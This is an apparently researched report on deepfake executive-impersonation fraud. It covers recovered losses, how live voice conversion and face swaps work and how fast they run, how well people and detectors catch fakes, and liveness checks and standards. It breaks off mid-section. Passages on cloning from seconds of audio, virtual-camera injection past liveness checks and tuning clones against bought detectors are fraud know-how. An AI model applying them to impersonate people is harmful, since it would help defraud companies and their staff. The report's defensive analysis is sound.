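| Fideuram, 2026 | About €95 million | Mainly China and Hong Kong, and also Portugal | About €59 million |
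| Alleged US scheme, 2024–2026 | More than $129 million | Accounts in nine countries, then cryptocurrency | None reported |

The American part of the 2020 investigation shows how little a single country may be able to recover. Two transfers totaling $416,000, about 1% of the loss, went to accounts at one US bank. The US Department of Justice applied for an order to collect the bank's records in October 2021, 21 months after the transfers. By then it was looking for evidence, and the money was unlikely to still be in the accounts.

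Fideuram did much better because it reached some of the receiving banks in time, contacting them directly through the channels banks use to report fraud. One in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. Recovering money from Portugal took longer. Milan prosecutors worked with magistrates in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and in May a Milan judge ordered the seizure of €13 million in Portugal. A seizure holds the money but does not by itself return it, so Fideuram may have had less than €59 million back in its own accounts.

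Reuters and most Italian reports put the amount still missing at about €36 million in September 2026, while La Stampa gives €39.5 million. Some of the money passed through Malta, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and a Canadian transfer platform, and some reached two Bitcoin wallets, according to Zazoom Social News' *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026). Investigators have asked several countries for help and hope to reach the cryptocurrency before the thieves convert it to ordinary money.

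## How are a face and a voice faked during a live call?

Published systems can convert a caller's voice into someone else's in about 80 to 210 milliseconds. Converting a face takes from 50 milliseconds to well over a second, depending on the method. If a language model supplies the words instead of a human operator, the reply may take about another second.

### Two ways to copy a voice

Text-to-speech software reads written words aloud, and many current systems can do so in the voice of anyone whose recording the user supplies. With voice conversion, an operator talks and the software makes the speech sound like another person. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes "zero-shot" conversion, in which the system has never trained on the target's voice and works only from a sample of it.

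Text-to-speech is good enough for a voicemail or a recorded speech, but it is awkward in a conversation because somebody has to type each answer, and even a short sentence takes a few seconds. With voice conversion, the operator can talk, hesitate and interrupt like anyone else.

Both methods commonly use a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. *Zero-VC* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides a recording into short frames, computes a list of numbers for each frame and averages the lists, giving more weight to the frames that reveal most about the speaker. The final list has the same length however long the recording is. Researchers compare two voices by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

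The rest of the converter works in steps of 20 ms. One network turns the operator's speech into a description of its sounds and intonation, and another combines that description with the target's embedding to make new audio. The output can retain traces of the operator's voice, so the researchers disguised the input voices during training to give the network less of the original voice to copy. The converted speech scored 0.52 for similarity to the target and 0.17 for similarity to the operator. Listeners rated the likeness 3.88 out of 5.

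### What a clone needs and what it misses

A few seconds of recorded speech can now be enough to clone a voice, so a single interview with an executive probably provides enough. Li and colleagues trained their converter with two-second samples of the target voice, and *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports similarity above 0.72 in 11 languages from single reference recordings.

Text-to-speech imitates the target's voice more closely than live conversion does. *PilotTTS* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.815 in English, with errors in 1.5% of words. The papers may not have used the same software to score similarity, so the comparison is rough. In *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026), similarity on one test rose from 67% to 75% when the system received a transcript along with the voice sample and continued speaking from where the sample ended.

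An embedding captures the sound of a voice much better than the manner of speaking, because pitch, pace and stress change from moment to moment and one fixed list of numbers cannot record that. Li and colleagues deliberately keep the operator's delivery, so the result has the sound of the target's voice with the operator's timing and emotion, and probably much of the operator's accent. If the fraudsters in the 2019 case used voice conversion, the operator may have had to supply the German accent and melody that convinced the victim.

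Researchers are working on cloning a speaker's style as well as their voice. *PilotTTS* handles a speaker's stable identity and changing style separately, and *Conan*, by Zhang, Tian and Duan, also extracts style from the voice sample. They wrote in July 2025 that live converters still struggled to preserve meaning, sound natural and adapt to unfamiliar speakers. A voice clone can't supply verbal habits, such as a favourite phrase or a nickname for a colleague, so these have to come from whoever chooses the words.

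### Replacing a face or animating a photograph

A face swap keeps the operator's hair, neck and room and changes only the face. The software repeats the same steps throughout the call:

1. It finds the operator's face in the picture and marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.
2. It cuts out the face and turns and scales it to a standard position.
3. A network generates a new face with the target's features and the operator's expression, gaze and head angle. It learns the target's features from one or more photographs, or from earlier training on that person.
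4. The software makes a mask that marks which parts of the picture belong to the face.
5. It puts the new face back and blends the edges.

The software blends the new face into the original picture using a weighted average, m × new face + (1 − m) × original picture. In the system that Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, the weight m falls smoothly from 1 in the middle of the face to 0 outside it, which avoids a visible seam.

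Reenactment animates a photograph of the target to match the operator's movements. *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming* (Li, Pun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that measures the operator's expression and the rotation, position and size of the head. The system applies the head measurements to points on the target's face, and a generator then draws the whole picture.

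The operator's face does not appear in a reenactment, so it matters less whether they look like the person they are impersonating. But the system has to invent whatever the photograph doesn't show, so clothing, for example, can change gradually over a long video. Li, Pun and colleagues reduced this drift by using earlier frames as extra reference pictures.

### Do profiles, hands and changing light still cause errors?

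Profiles are difficult because some of the marked points disappear as the head turns, and the system may only have photographs of the target from the front. When a hand crosses the face, the software may paint the new face over the fingers. Lighting is also difficult because the target's photograph has its own shadows, while the new face needs shadows that match the light in the operator's room. Many systems also process each frame separately, so small errors can change from one frame to the next and look like flicker.

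Covering part of the face with a hand no longer reliably exposes a live face swap. For *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), Firc, Drtil and colleagues recorded 108 live sessions in which six people turned their heads, changed expression and covered parts of their faces, either undisguised or behind one of two live face swaps. Software then scored how artificial each clip looked. One of the swaps was harder to detect when people covered part of their face than when they sat still. That swap used a mask that left objects in front of the face untouched, which probably explains the result, but the researchers did not repeat the test without the mask.

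Turning the head still seemed to help expose both swaps, but with only six people the improvement could be due to chance. The sessions took place in diffuse daylight, so they did not test changing light.

Luo and colleagues measured how far the light on a swapped face differed from the light in the original video. Their system's error was about half that of the system they built on, and an older frame-by-frame swap did almost as well. A less obvious lighting fault appeared in *MYSTIQUE* (2026), where copying the light from the operator's face also copied some of the face's shape, giving some targets a rounder face or wider jaws. The researchers reduced this with a second pass. One of the models in their system also left the ears and neck unchanged, which a colleague who knows the target well might notice.

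### How long does one answer take?

The delay that matters is the time between the end of the victim's question and the moment the victim hears the reply begin. In *AVTR-1*, Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026) calculate this delay for an interactive avatar, a generated figure that speaks and moves during a call using words supplied by a language model. They allow 40 ms to capture sound, 21 ms to encode it, 12 ms for the network, 40 ms for a buffer that evens out late arrivals, 1 ms to decode and 15 ms for the loudspeaker. The total is 129 ms in one direction, a figure that can also be used to estimate the delay with a human operator.

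| Stage | Ordinary video call (ms) | Operator with a converted voice (ms) | Avatar with a language model (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question travels to the other side | 129 | 129 | 119 |
| Pause before the reply begins | 200 | 200 | 1,090 |
| Software converts the voice or animates the face | 0 | 77–212 | 454 |
| Reply travels back | 129 | 129 | 94 |
| Total | 458 | 535–670 | 1,757 |

The conversion times are 77 ms, from *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025), and 212 ms, from *MeanVC* (2025). *MeanVC* needs 160 ms to collect a piece of speech and about 52 ms to process it on an ordinary processor. The avatar's 1,090 ms covers recognising the question, detecting that the speaker has finished, writing a reply and starting to speak it. The 12 ms network delay assumes a nearby server, so the delays in all three columns would be longer on a call between continents.

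The estimate for an ordinary call is close to what one experiment measured. Route Fifty's *Got Zoom Fatigue?* (2021) reports that the same pairs of friends left an average gap between speakers of 135 ms in person and 487 ms over Zoom. The match is partly coincidence, because the study's transmission lag was only about 30 to 70 ms, according to the University of Michigan's *Zoom disrupts the rhythm of conversation*. Julie Boland, the study's lead author, thinks that even short, variable lags upset the rhythm people use to time their replies.

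Lips and sound have to match to within roughly one frame, according to *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026), so the software has to delay whichever it finishes first, the face or the voice. The face therefore adds to the total delay only if it takes longer than the voice. The frame-by-frame swap that Luo and colleagues tested took 50 ms, so it would have to wait for the sound.

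Many newer face systems use diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into a picture over several steps. Luo and colleagues' face swap uses a closely related method. It produces 21 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, but each run takes 1.8 seconds, which would push the total delay past two seconds. The camera would also have to capture the frames for each run before it starts. The system Luo and colleagues built on took 45 seconds.

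Li, Pun and colleagues report a delay of about 250 ms for their reenactment method, compared with 7 to 15 seconds for earlier diffusion methods. That figure is the average time between groups of four frames, but each group goes through four rounds of refinement before it appears, so the picture may lag about a second behind the operator.

### Would anyone notice the pause?

The most common gap between speakers is about 200 ms, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* cites averages that vary by language, from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish. *Neural Sensitivity to Conversational Inter‐Speaker Gaps in the Broad Autism Phenotype* (Neo, Witkowiak and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with recorded phone calls in which one friend agreed to a favour after either 200 or 700 ms. Listeners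 rated the 700 ms answers more negatively.

On that evidence, an operator's delay of 535 to 670 ms would hardly stand out from an ordinary video call, while an avatar's 1.8 seconds would be noticeable. But people who notice a pause may not suspect a fake. *Using Linguistic Ethnography to Study Video Consultations* describes a patient who repeated himself because a nurse seemed to have gone silent. She had answered within 200 ms, but he didn't realise that the connection had delayed her reply. An employee on a faked call would probably blame the connection. A pause of nearly two seconds would also seem normal after a difficult question about a contract, though odd after "Can you hear me?"

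### Playing a recording

A pre-recorded fake doesn't have to be generated in real time, so its makers can use the best software, however slow, and discard bad attempts. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes a way to add a voice cloned from one clip to models that generate sound and video together. With this method, criminals would no longer need to make the sound and video separately and match the lips afterwards.

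Attackers may be able to replay real footage instead of generating a fake. *Don't Trust a Familiar Face in a Video Call Scam* (David, 2026) reports an FBI alert about North Korean thieves who secretly record victims' webcams and replay the clips on fake calls to people the victims know. The thieves say that the new target's audio is broken and offer a "fix" that installs malicious software. The FBI says they have stolen more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months. Because the footage is real, it contains no generation errors to find. The audio excuse also explains why the person on screen doesn't answer, much as the impostors' seniority did in the Arup call.

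### A human operator behind the fake

This arrangement is the most flexible because the operator can answer any question and remember what was said last week. But the operator has to speak the right language and know enough about the business.

The figures for voice and face come from separate tests, and a complete set-up may be slower than their sum. In Firc and colleagues' sessions, people behind a face swap typically took 1.0 second longer to complete a requested gesture in a way the checking software accepted. That is far more than the 50 ms in Luo and colleagues' test. Some of the difference may have arisen because gestures were harder for the software to recognise on a generated face. The participants performed gestures rather than holding a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how a victim would react.

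### A language model that supplies the words

The avatar in the table uses a chain of programs that turn speech into text, write a reply and read it aloud. A speech-to-speech model takes in speech and produces speech directly, and a full-duplex model can also listen while it talks. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports a delay of about 300 ms, with 94% accuracy in judging when to speak. If that delay replaced the 1,090 ms in the table, the avatar's total would fall to about 970 ms. Chains are also getting faster, and *HiThink Turn* (2026) reports a delay of 625 ms for one.

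Some published delay figures are misleadingly low. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that a widely used test counts a reply that starts too early as having no delay. Faster systems can also interrupt more often. In *D2* (2026), the fastest version replied in 0.52 seconds but stayed silent through only 21% of the short pauses in a user's speech, while a version that took 1.38 seconds stayed silent through 62%. Frequent interruptions might be believable from an impostor posing as an impatient chief executive, but would be less so from one posing as a lawyer.

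In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to short conversations and judged whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. Nine speech-to-speech systems passed as human between 7% and 31% of the time, while real people were judged human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems did nearly as well as humans on logic and memory within a short conversation, but their rhythm, emotion and personality revealed them as machines. Scripted text-to-speech conversations fooled listeners more often than most of the systems did.

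Those results are a poor guide to fraud in late 2026. The researchers had collected the judgments by September 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The listeners also knew they might be hearing a machine, while an employee on a work call gets no such warning. But the researchers also evened out the pauses and removed conversations in which a system admitted what it was, and both steps made the machines harder to detect.

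An avatar also has to look as if it is listening. Kravtsov and colleagues found that a person's speech helped to predict the later movements of the researchers' avatar, as it does for real listeners. It did not help for generated faces that received only their own side of the audio. The test shows that the avatar reacts to speech, but not that its reactions look natural. When someone interrupts, the system keeps talking for an average of about 0.4 seconds after the language model signals it to stop.

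Longer conversations are still harder to fake. *InteractiveAvatar* (2026) says that earlier avatars could not follow a long exchange, and adds a reasoning module and a visual memory that work in real time. *Context Spanning* (2026), which connects a fast speech model to a separate language model, reports remaining weakness in conversations where each turn depends on earlier ones.

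## Can people or software tell that a caller is fake?

People often mistake a voice clone for a real voice, even when they know a clip may be fake. The best software hardly ever makes that mistake on clean recordings, but compression makes detectors less accurate, and many fail on fakes unlike those in their training data. If a company runs even a good detector on every call, most of its alarms will be false, because almost every call is real.

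### How well do people recognise a fake?

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right 55.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The average was 57% for video and 62% for audio, but the audio figure came from only eight results and its 95% confidence interval ran from 38% to 83%. From these results, the researchers could not rule out that people were guessing.

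Later experiments tested better voice clones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial service. One group of 300 listeners judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Another 304 heard two clips at a time and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without knowing that some voices were clones. The second task is closer to a real fraud, because an employee on the phone is more likely to wonder whether the caller is the boss than whether the voice is synthetic. In that task, the typical listener accepted a clone as the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

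*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners called clones human almost as often as they called real voices human. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips, which may have made the real voices sound less human. They also tested voices that software had invented rather than copied, and listeners called only about 40% of those human. A synthetic persona might therefore be easier to recognise as fake than a clone. But the test used 2024 software, and a persona's makers could give it the cloned voice of someone obscure.

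*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, an online game that collected 35,532 judgments of real speech and of fakes from 138 systems. Players recognised fakes about as often as in a 2021 version of the game, but their accuracy on real voices fell from 73% to 64%. They did worst on fakes from commercial systems, identifying 61% of them.

| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes called fake | Real voices called real |
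|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in a mixed test | 50 | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |

Results for video vary even more. *Is this real?* cites earlier studies with accuracies from 58% to 89%, probably because some of the fakes were much better than others. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people who judged videos with sound recognised 72% of the fakes and 79% of the real clips. They were equally confident about both, so an employee who feels sure about a face on the screen may still be wrong.

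### Does it help to know the speaker?

The evidence is mixed on whether someone who talks to the boss every week is harder to fool than a stranger. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played 1,290 listeners pairs of clips of 100 public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the same speaker in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two real recordings made on different occasions. The acceptance rate for clones was therefore about 85% of the rate for real recordings, which is close to the result in Barrington and colleagues' experiment. However, listeners could name the first speaker in only about a fifth of the trials, so the results mostly describe people who didn't know the speaker's voice.

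Tang and Groh also review earlier research in which people often mistook two recordings of one speaker for two different people, though less often when they knew the speaker. This could help a fraudster, because an employee who has heard the boss tired, hoarse and on bad connections may be more willing to excuse a clone that sounds slightly wrong.

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers cloned the voice of a university professor whom the listeners knew. The listeners identified the clone correctly only 37% of the time. Participants in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) often recognised whose voice a clone imitated and then compared it with the original. Listeners can therefore recognise a voice and still doubt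 it, but an employee who notices a mismatch may assume that the boss has a cold.

A language model might supply the familiar turns of phrase that a voice clone lacks. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested this in text chats. They gave the model ten years of one researcher's private messages, then asked 20 friends and colleagues to chat with the researcher and the model at the same time. Participants picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to distinguish the result from guessing. They had to keep to a set topic, so they couldn't ask about a shared memory, as a suspicious colleague might. Few fraudsters would have ten years of an executive's messages, but someone who had broken into the executive's email account might have enough.

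### Do warnings and training help?

A warning seems to make people doubt real voices as well as fake ones. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, listeners who did not know about the clones rejected them about one time in six. Those who had to decide whether each voice was AI-generated caught 61% of the clones, but also called a third of the real voices fake. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough. Lavan and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their listeners called 81% of a set of real recordings human when the other voices were unconvincing invented ones, but 62% of the same recordings when the other voices were good clones.

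Training listeners improves their detection of fakes by a few percentage points at best. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, found that playing listeners examples of fakes beforehand raised their AUC from 73.8% to 75.5%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real clip, so guessing would give 50%. Müller and Choong's players saw the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen. Some of that rise may have come from the worst players dropping out. Brief training in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

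Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65% in experiments that tried to improve detection, but these included help from software as well as training. An employee with 65% accuracy would still miss many fakes.

### How does a hurried call differ from a test clip?

Most of these experiments used short, clear clips. Those in Barrington and colleagues' study lasted five seconds on average, and Müller and Choong's players could replay a clip as often as they liked. About half the clips were fake, and the listeners' only task was to identify the fakes. But an employee hears the call once, over a phone line, while thinking about a payment, and has probably never received a fake call before.

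*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real scam by using scripts about bank fraud, taxes and prizes. Its 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. But the experiment used only two human readers and two synthetic voices, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general. None of the voices imitated anyone the listeners knew.

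Distraction may matter less than one would expect. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to judge whether newsreaders' voices were fake while watching for a particular pair of digits on a screen. Their accuracy was 66%, compared with 68% when they only had to listen, and the difference was not statistically significant. But watching for digits is a mild distraction compared with pressure from a chief executive to send a large payment quickly.

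A real call also gives the employee some advantages. It lasts longer than five seconds, and Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately. The employee can ask questions, and may know that the company would never buy the business in question. But a suspicious employee may still pay. Bhatti and colleagues cite an earlier study of telephone scams in which people often complied even though they had said they were suspicious. None of the experiments here put an unsuspecting employee on a live call with a clone of their boss, so a company can't use the percentages to estimate how many of its staff would pay.

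### What does detection software look for?

A detector gives each clip a score, often between 0 for real and 1 for synthetic, and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Developers train the detector on recordings labelled real or fake, and it learns whatever patterns separate the two groups. Many video detectors rely on fine detail that generators leave in the picture. Audio detectors may use measurements such as pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract, or features that a large network has learned from speech.

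The patterns a detector learns may have little to do with whether a voice is fake. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) points out that in standard training sets the speaker's identity is often linked to the "real" or "fake" label. If every recording of a speaker is real, the detector can label those clips correctly by recognising the speaker, but this doesn't help it judge a call from a finance director whose voice it has never processed.

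New generators cause a similar problem because they may not leave the same traces as old ones. Mai and colleagues found that detectors separated real and fake clips perfectly when the test resembled the training data. On unfamiliar material, the AUC fell to 25%, far worse than guessing, because the detectors often labelled real voices as fake.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes in circulation, using 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio collected from social media and from users of a detection service. The AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by about half compared with older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), and human forensic analysts were more accurate.

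### How good are detectors in late 2026?

Commercial audio detectors have improved much since then. Podonos, which runs an independent leaderboard, tests them on 4,524 short English clips and keeps the answers private. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for the top-ranked company, Neural Defend, describe the results of 29 October 2026 in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Neural Defend's two detectors each made three errors, an accuracy of 99.93%. In May, the leading system made errors on 1.95% of the clips.

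Some detectors do worse. Reality Defender's product wrongly flagged 54% of the real clips it accepted for analysis, and most free, downloadable detectors were about as accurate as guessing. One of these, a version of AASIST, was right 48% of the time on the Podonos test, although it had made errors on fewer than 1% of clips in a 2019 benchmark.

The winning score probably overstates how well the software would work on a suspicious phone call. The real clips come from three public collections of recordings, so a detector trained on the same collections might recognise their sound. The fakes come from text-to-speech and cloning systems, and the published description does not mention live voice conversion. Vendors can also see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so some bad scores may never appear.

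Müller and Choong's detector was 94.5% accurate, compared with 69% for people on the same clips. Its accuracy fell to 84% on fakes from systems that generate speech the way a language model generates text. Many open-source systems work this way, and their fakes are among the hardest for people to recognise. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells voice generators and detectors.

### What does a phone line or a video call do to accuracy?

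Phone networks and video services compress calls to save bandwidth, which discards some of the detail that detectors use. A traditional phone line keeps only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz. Podonos has released telephone versions of its clips, but Selvarajan and colleagues report that it has published no results for them yet.

Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a simple detector that used 36 measurements of each voice. Compression raised its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it flags real speech) from 9.5% to 23.5%. The rate rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, for a version that used only four measurements, all of the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. The best commercial products are much more complex, and compression might reduce their accuracy less.

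Compression can also make detectors mistake real speech for fake. Some newer formats use a neural network to rebuild the voice at the receiving end, and many speech generators finish with the same kind of step. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that some detectors flagged real speech that had passed through such a format. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found more errors at lower bitrates, although some formats mainly caused errors on real speech and another mainly caused detectors to miss fakes. A company therefore needs to test a detector on its own phone system before relying on the vendor's figures.

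Heavy compression had a similar effect on video. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, measured AUC losses of 13 to 22 points in three older detectors. In *SynthForensics* (2026), the average for 15 detectors fell by 8 to 23 points, depending on the set of videos, and the strongest detectors lost 25 to 40 points on one set. Neither experiment used recordings of real video calls, and *SynthForensics* tested videos generated from text or images rather than face swaps.

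### How often is an alarm right?

When fakes are rare, most of even an accurate detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real calls. If one call in 100,000 is fake, then 100,000 calls produce about 0.95 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is correct.

Now suppose the company screens only calls that give payment instructions, and one in 200 of these is fake. In 200 such calls, the detector raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and 1.99 false ones, so about one alarm in three is right. The detector is the same in both cases, but here it has far fewer real calls to flag by mistake.

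The share of alarms that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of calls that are fake, d is the share of fake calls the detector catches, and f is the share of real calls it wrongly flags. The table applies this formula to the example and to two detectors described above.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real calls flagged | Correct alarms, all calls | Correct alarms, payment instructions |
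|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 1% | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 3 |
| Neural Defend's score on clean clips | Nearly 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 5 in 6 |
| Sukhdeve and colleagues' 36-measurement detector, compressed audio | 76.5% | 23.5% | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 62 |

The rates of one in 100,000 and one in 200 are assumptions, because nobody publishes the real ones. Many companies will receive fewer fake payment instructions than that. But if a company used even the best detector on the Podonos leaderboard to screen all its calls, it would get about a hundred false alarms for every fake, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

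### Where is a detector worth using?

A detector makes the most sense on calls that could lead to a large payment. With 1,000 such calls a year, the example detector would raise about 15 alarms, five of them correct. An employee could check each alarm with a callback in a few minutes. Screening has to start early in a deal because the account details may come later in writing, as they did at Fideuram.

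Detectors are fast enough to run throughout a call. Neural Defend says its faster model takes 89 milliseconds to check each clip, with clips averaging 4.8 seconds. A chief executive's anger doesn't affect software, and an alarm gives a junior employee a reason to pause the payment without accusing the boss of anything. People and detectors tend to make different mistakes, according to research that Müller and Choong cite, so using both should catch some fakes that one alone would miss.

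The main argument against detectors is that criminals can prepare for them. Many vendors sell their detectors to anyone, so a gang could buy one and adjust its clone until the software stopped flagging it. A detector's score on a fixed set of clips doesn't measure how well it resists this kind of adjustment. Software on the company's phone system would also miss a WhatsApp call to an executive's own phone. And a detector has no synthetic voice to find when the voice belongs to a human mimic or, as at Fideuram, to the real chairman.

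Staff may also take the lack of an alarm as proof that the caller is real. In the payment example, about one in 3,900 unflagged calls is still fake. On a $10 million transfer, that is an expected loss of roughly $2,500, far more than a callback costs, so a company should call back on a payment that size whether or not the detector raises an alarm.

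## What does a liveness check prove?

A liveness check can show that a living person is at the camera or microphone, as long as the picture and sound come from that device. It doesn't show who the person is or what they are authorized to approve. In experiments, asking the person to perform unusual tasks made fakes easier to detect, but several tasks that had exposed older fakes failed to expose newer ones.

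### Passive and active checks

Liveness checks come from biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies. Many people first encounter one when they take a selfie in a bank's app to open an account.

A passive check analyses the image or sound without requiring the user to do anything. It might look for glare from a screen or the flatness of a printed photograph. In an active check, the user has to turn their head, read out a phrase or face the screen while it changes colour.

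A random request is a good test for a pre-recorded fake, which can't follow an instruction that its makers didn't expect. A live fake is harder to expose because the operator can hear the instruction and obey it. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) describes an older system that asked callers to read out random text, then compared their face and voice with stored records. Its security depended on nobody being able to generate the right face and voice in time, but an operator with a live voice clone can read out the text.

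### Why an injection attack can get past a liveness check

Good liveness checks easily recognise a simple presentation attack, such as a screen held up to the lens. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, says this gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. They often do so with software that imitates a camera, according to ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*.

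A check that looks for glare, paper edges or a flat surface won't detect injected video, because the attacker never holds anything up to a camera. An active check can also miss the attack if it only confirms that the head moved, since a face swap copies the operator's movements. To catch it, the software has to look for errors in the generated picture or signs that the signal did not come from a real camera. A bank's app can inspect the phone it runs on, but an employee in a video meeting sees only the picture.

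Injection is also easier to repeat. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics warn that an attacker who finds a way to feed in false data can do it again many times, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Cameras could add a cryptographic signature to their video to show where it came from, which would force attackers to go back to holding something up to the lens, and ordinary liveness checks are good at catching that. The experts consider such signatures technically possible but don't expect them to become mandatory soon.

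### How do testers measure errors?

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for tests of presentation attack detection:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that the system rejects as attacks.

Firc and colleagues tested their system against live face swaps. It accepted two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true acceptance rate for attacks could be well under 1% or nearly 10%.

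If a bank used a check with these error rates on 10,000 applicants, 100 of them attackers, it would accept about three attackers and reject the other 97, along with about 1,100 genuine customers. Only about 8% of the people it rejected would be attackers, so the bank would need another way to identify the genuine customers among them.

An attacker with a 2.8% chance of passing a liveness check on each try would have about a 25% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, if the tries were independent. Even a check with a low error rate therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts.

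The rates describe only the attacks the testers tried. Firc and colleagues point out that injection through a virtual camera is outside the scope of ISO/IEC 30107-3, although they borrowed its measures. A product could pass a test under that standard without facing any injection attacks.

### What do the standards require in late 2026?

Standards for injection attacks are newer and less complete.

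| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Testing for presentation attacks | In use, 2023 edition |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Testing for injection attacks | Published November 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | Testing for injection attacks | Working draft in mid-2026, publication planned for 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 26655 | Testing for deepfakes in biometric systems | Approved project, in draft |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Identity checks and sign-in for US federal services | Final since July 2025 |

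SP 800-63-4, from the US standards institute NIST, sets three levels of assurance. At the middle level, organisations that run remote checks without staff present must detect presentation attacks and analyse the media for signs of AI generation, according to iProov (2025), which sells such checks. The part on enrolment, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also requires organisations to train the staff who check identities and to guard against collusion by employees. It recommends but does not require independent tests of fraud controls.

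A 2024 draft of the NIST rules allowed systems to let through up to 15% of attacks, according to comments submitted by FaceTec, another vendor.

CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) is a European technical specification for testing products against injection attacks. It does not evaluate cryptographic mechanisms. In mid-2026 it was the only such specification in operation, according to Biometric Update. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against it in June, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). In November Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, announced that its Android software had been certified at the top level. That certificate covers software inside a phone app, so it is little evidence of how secure a video meeting is.

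The international version, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, builds on the European specification and excludes presentation attacks, which the older standard covers. A separate ISO project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, aims to make deepfake detection tests comparable and repeatable.

In Europe, qualified trust service providers, which issue legally recognised electronic signatures, have until the end of 2026 to test their biometric systems against presentation and injection attacks, according to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026). These tests could make it harder for an impostor to obtain an electronic signature in an executive's name. But none of these documents requires anyone to check the participants in an ordinary business call.

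### Can an unusual request expose a live fake?

Researchers have tried asking callers to do things that are easy for a person but hard for deepfake software. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed requests such as pressing on the nose or turning around completely. Because the software is trained mostly on normal speech and faces, it should either leave out the action or make obvious mistakes.

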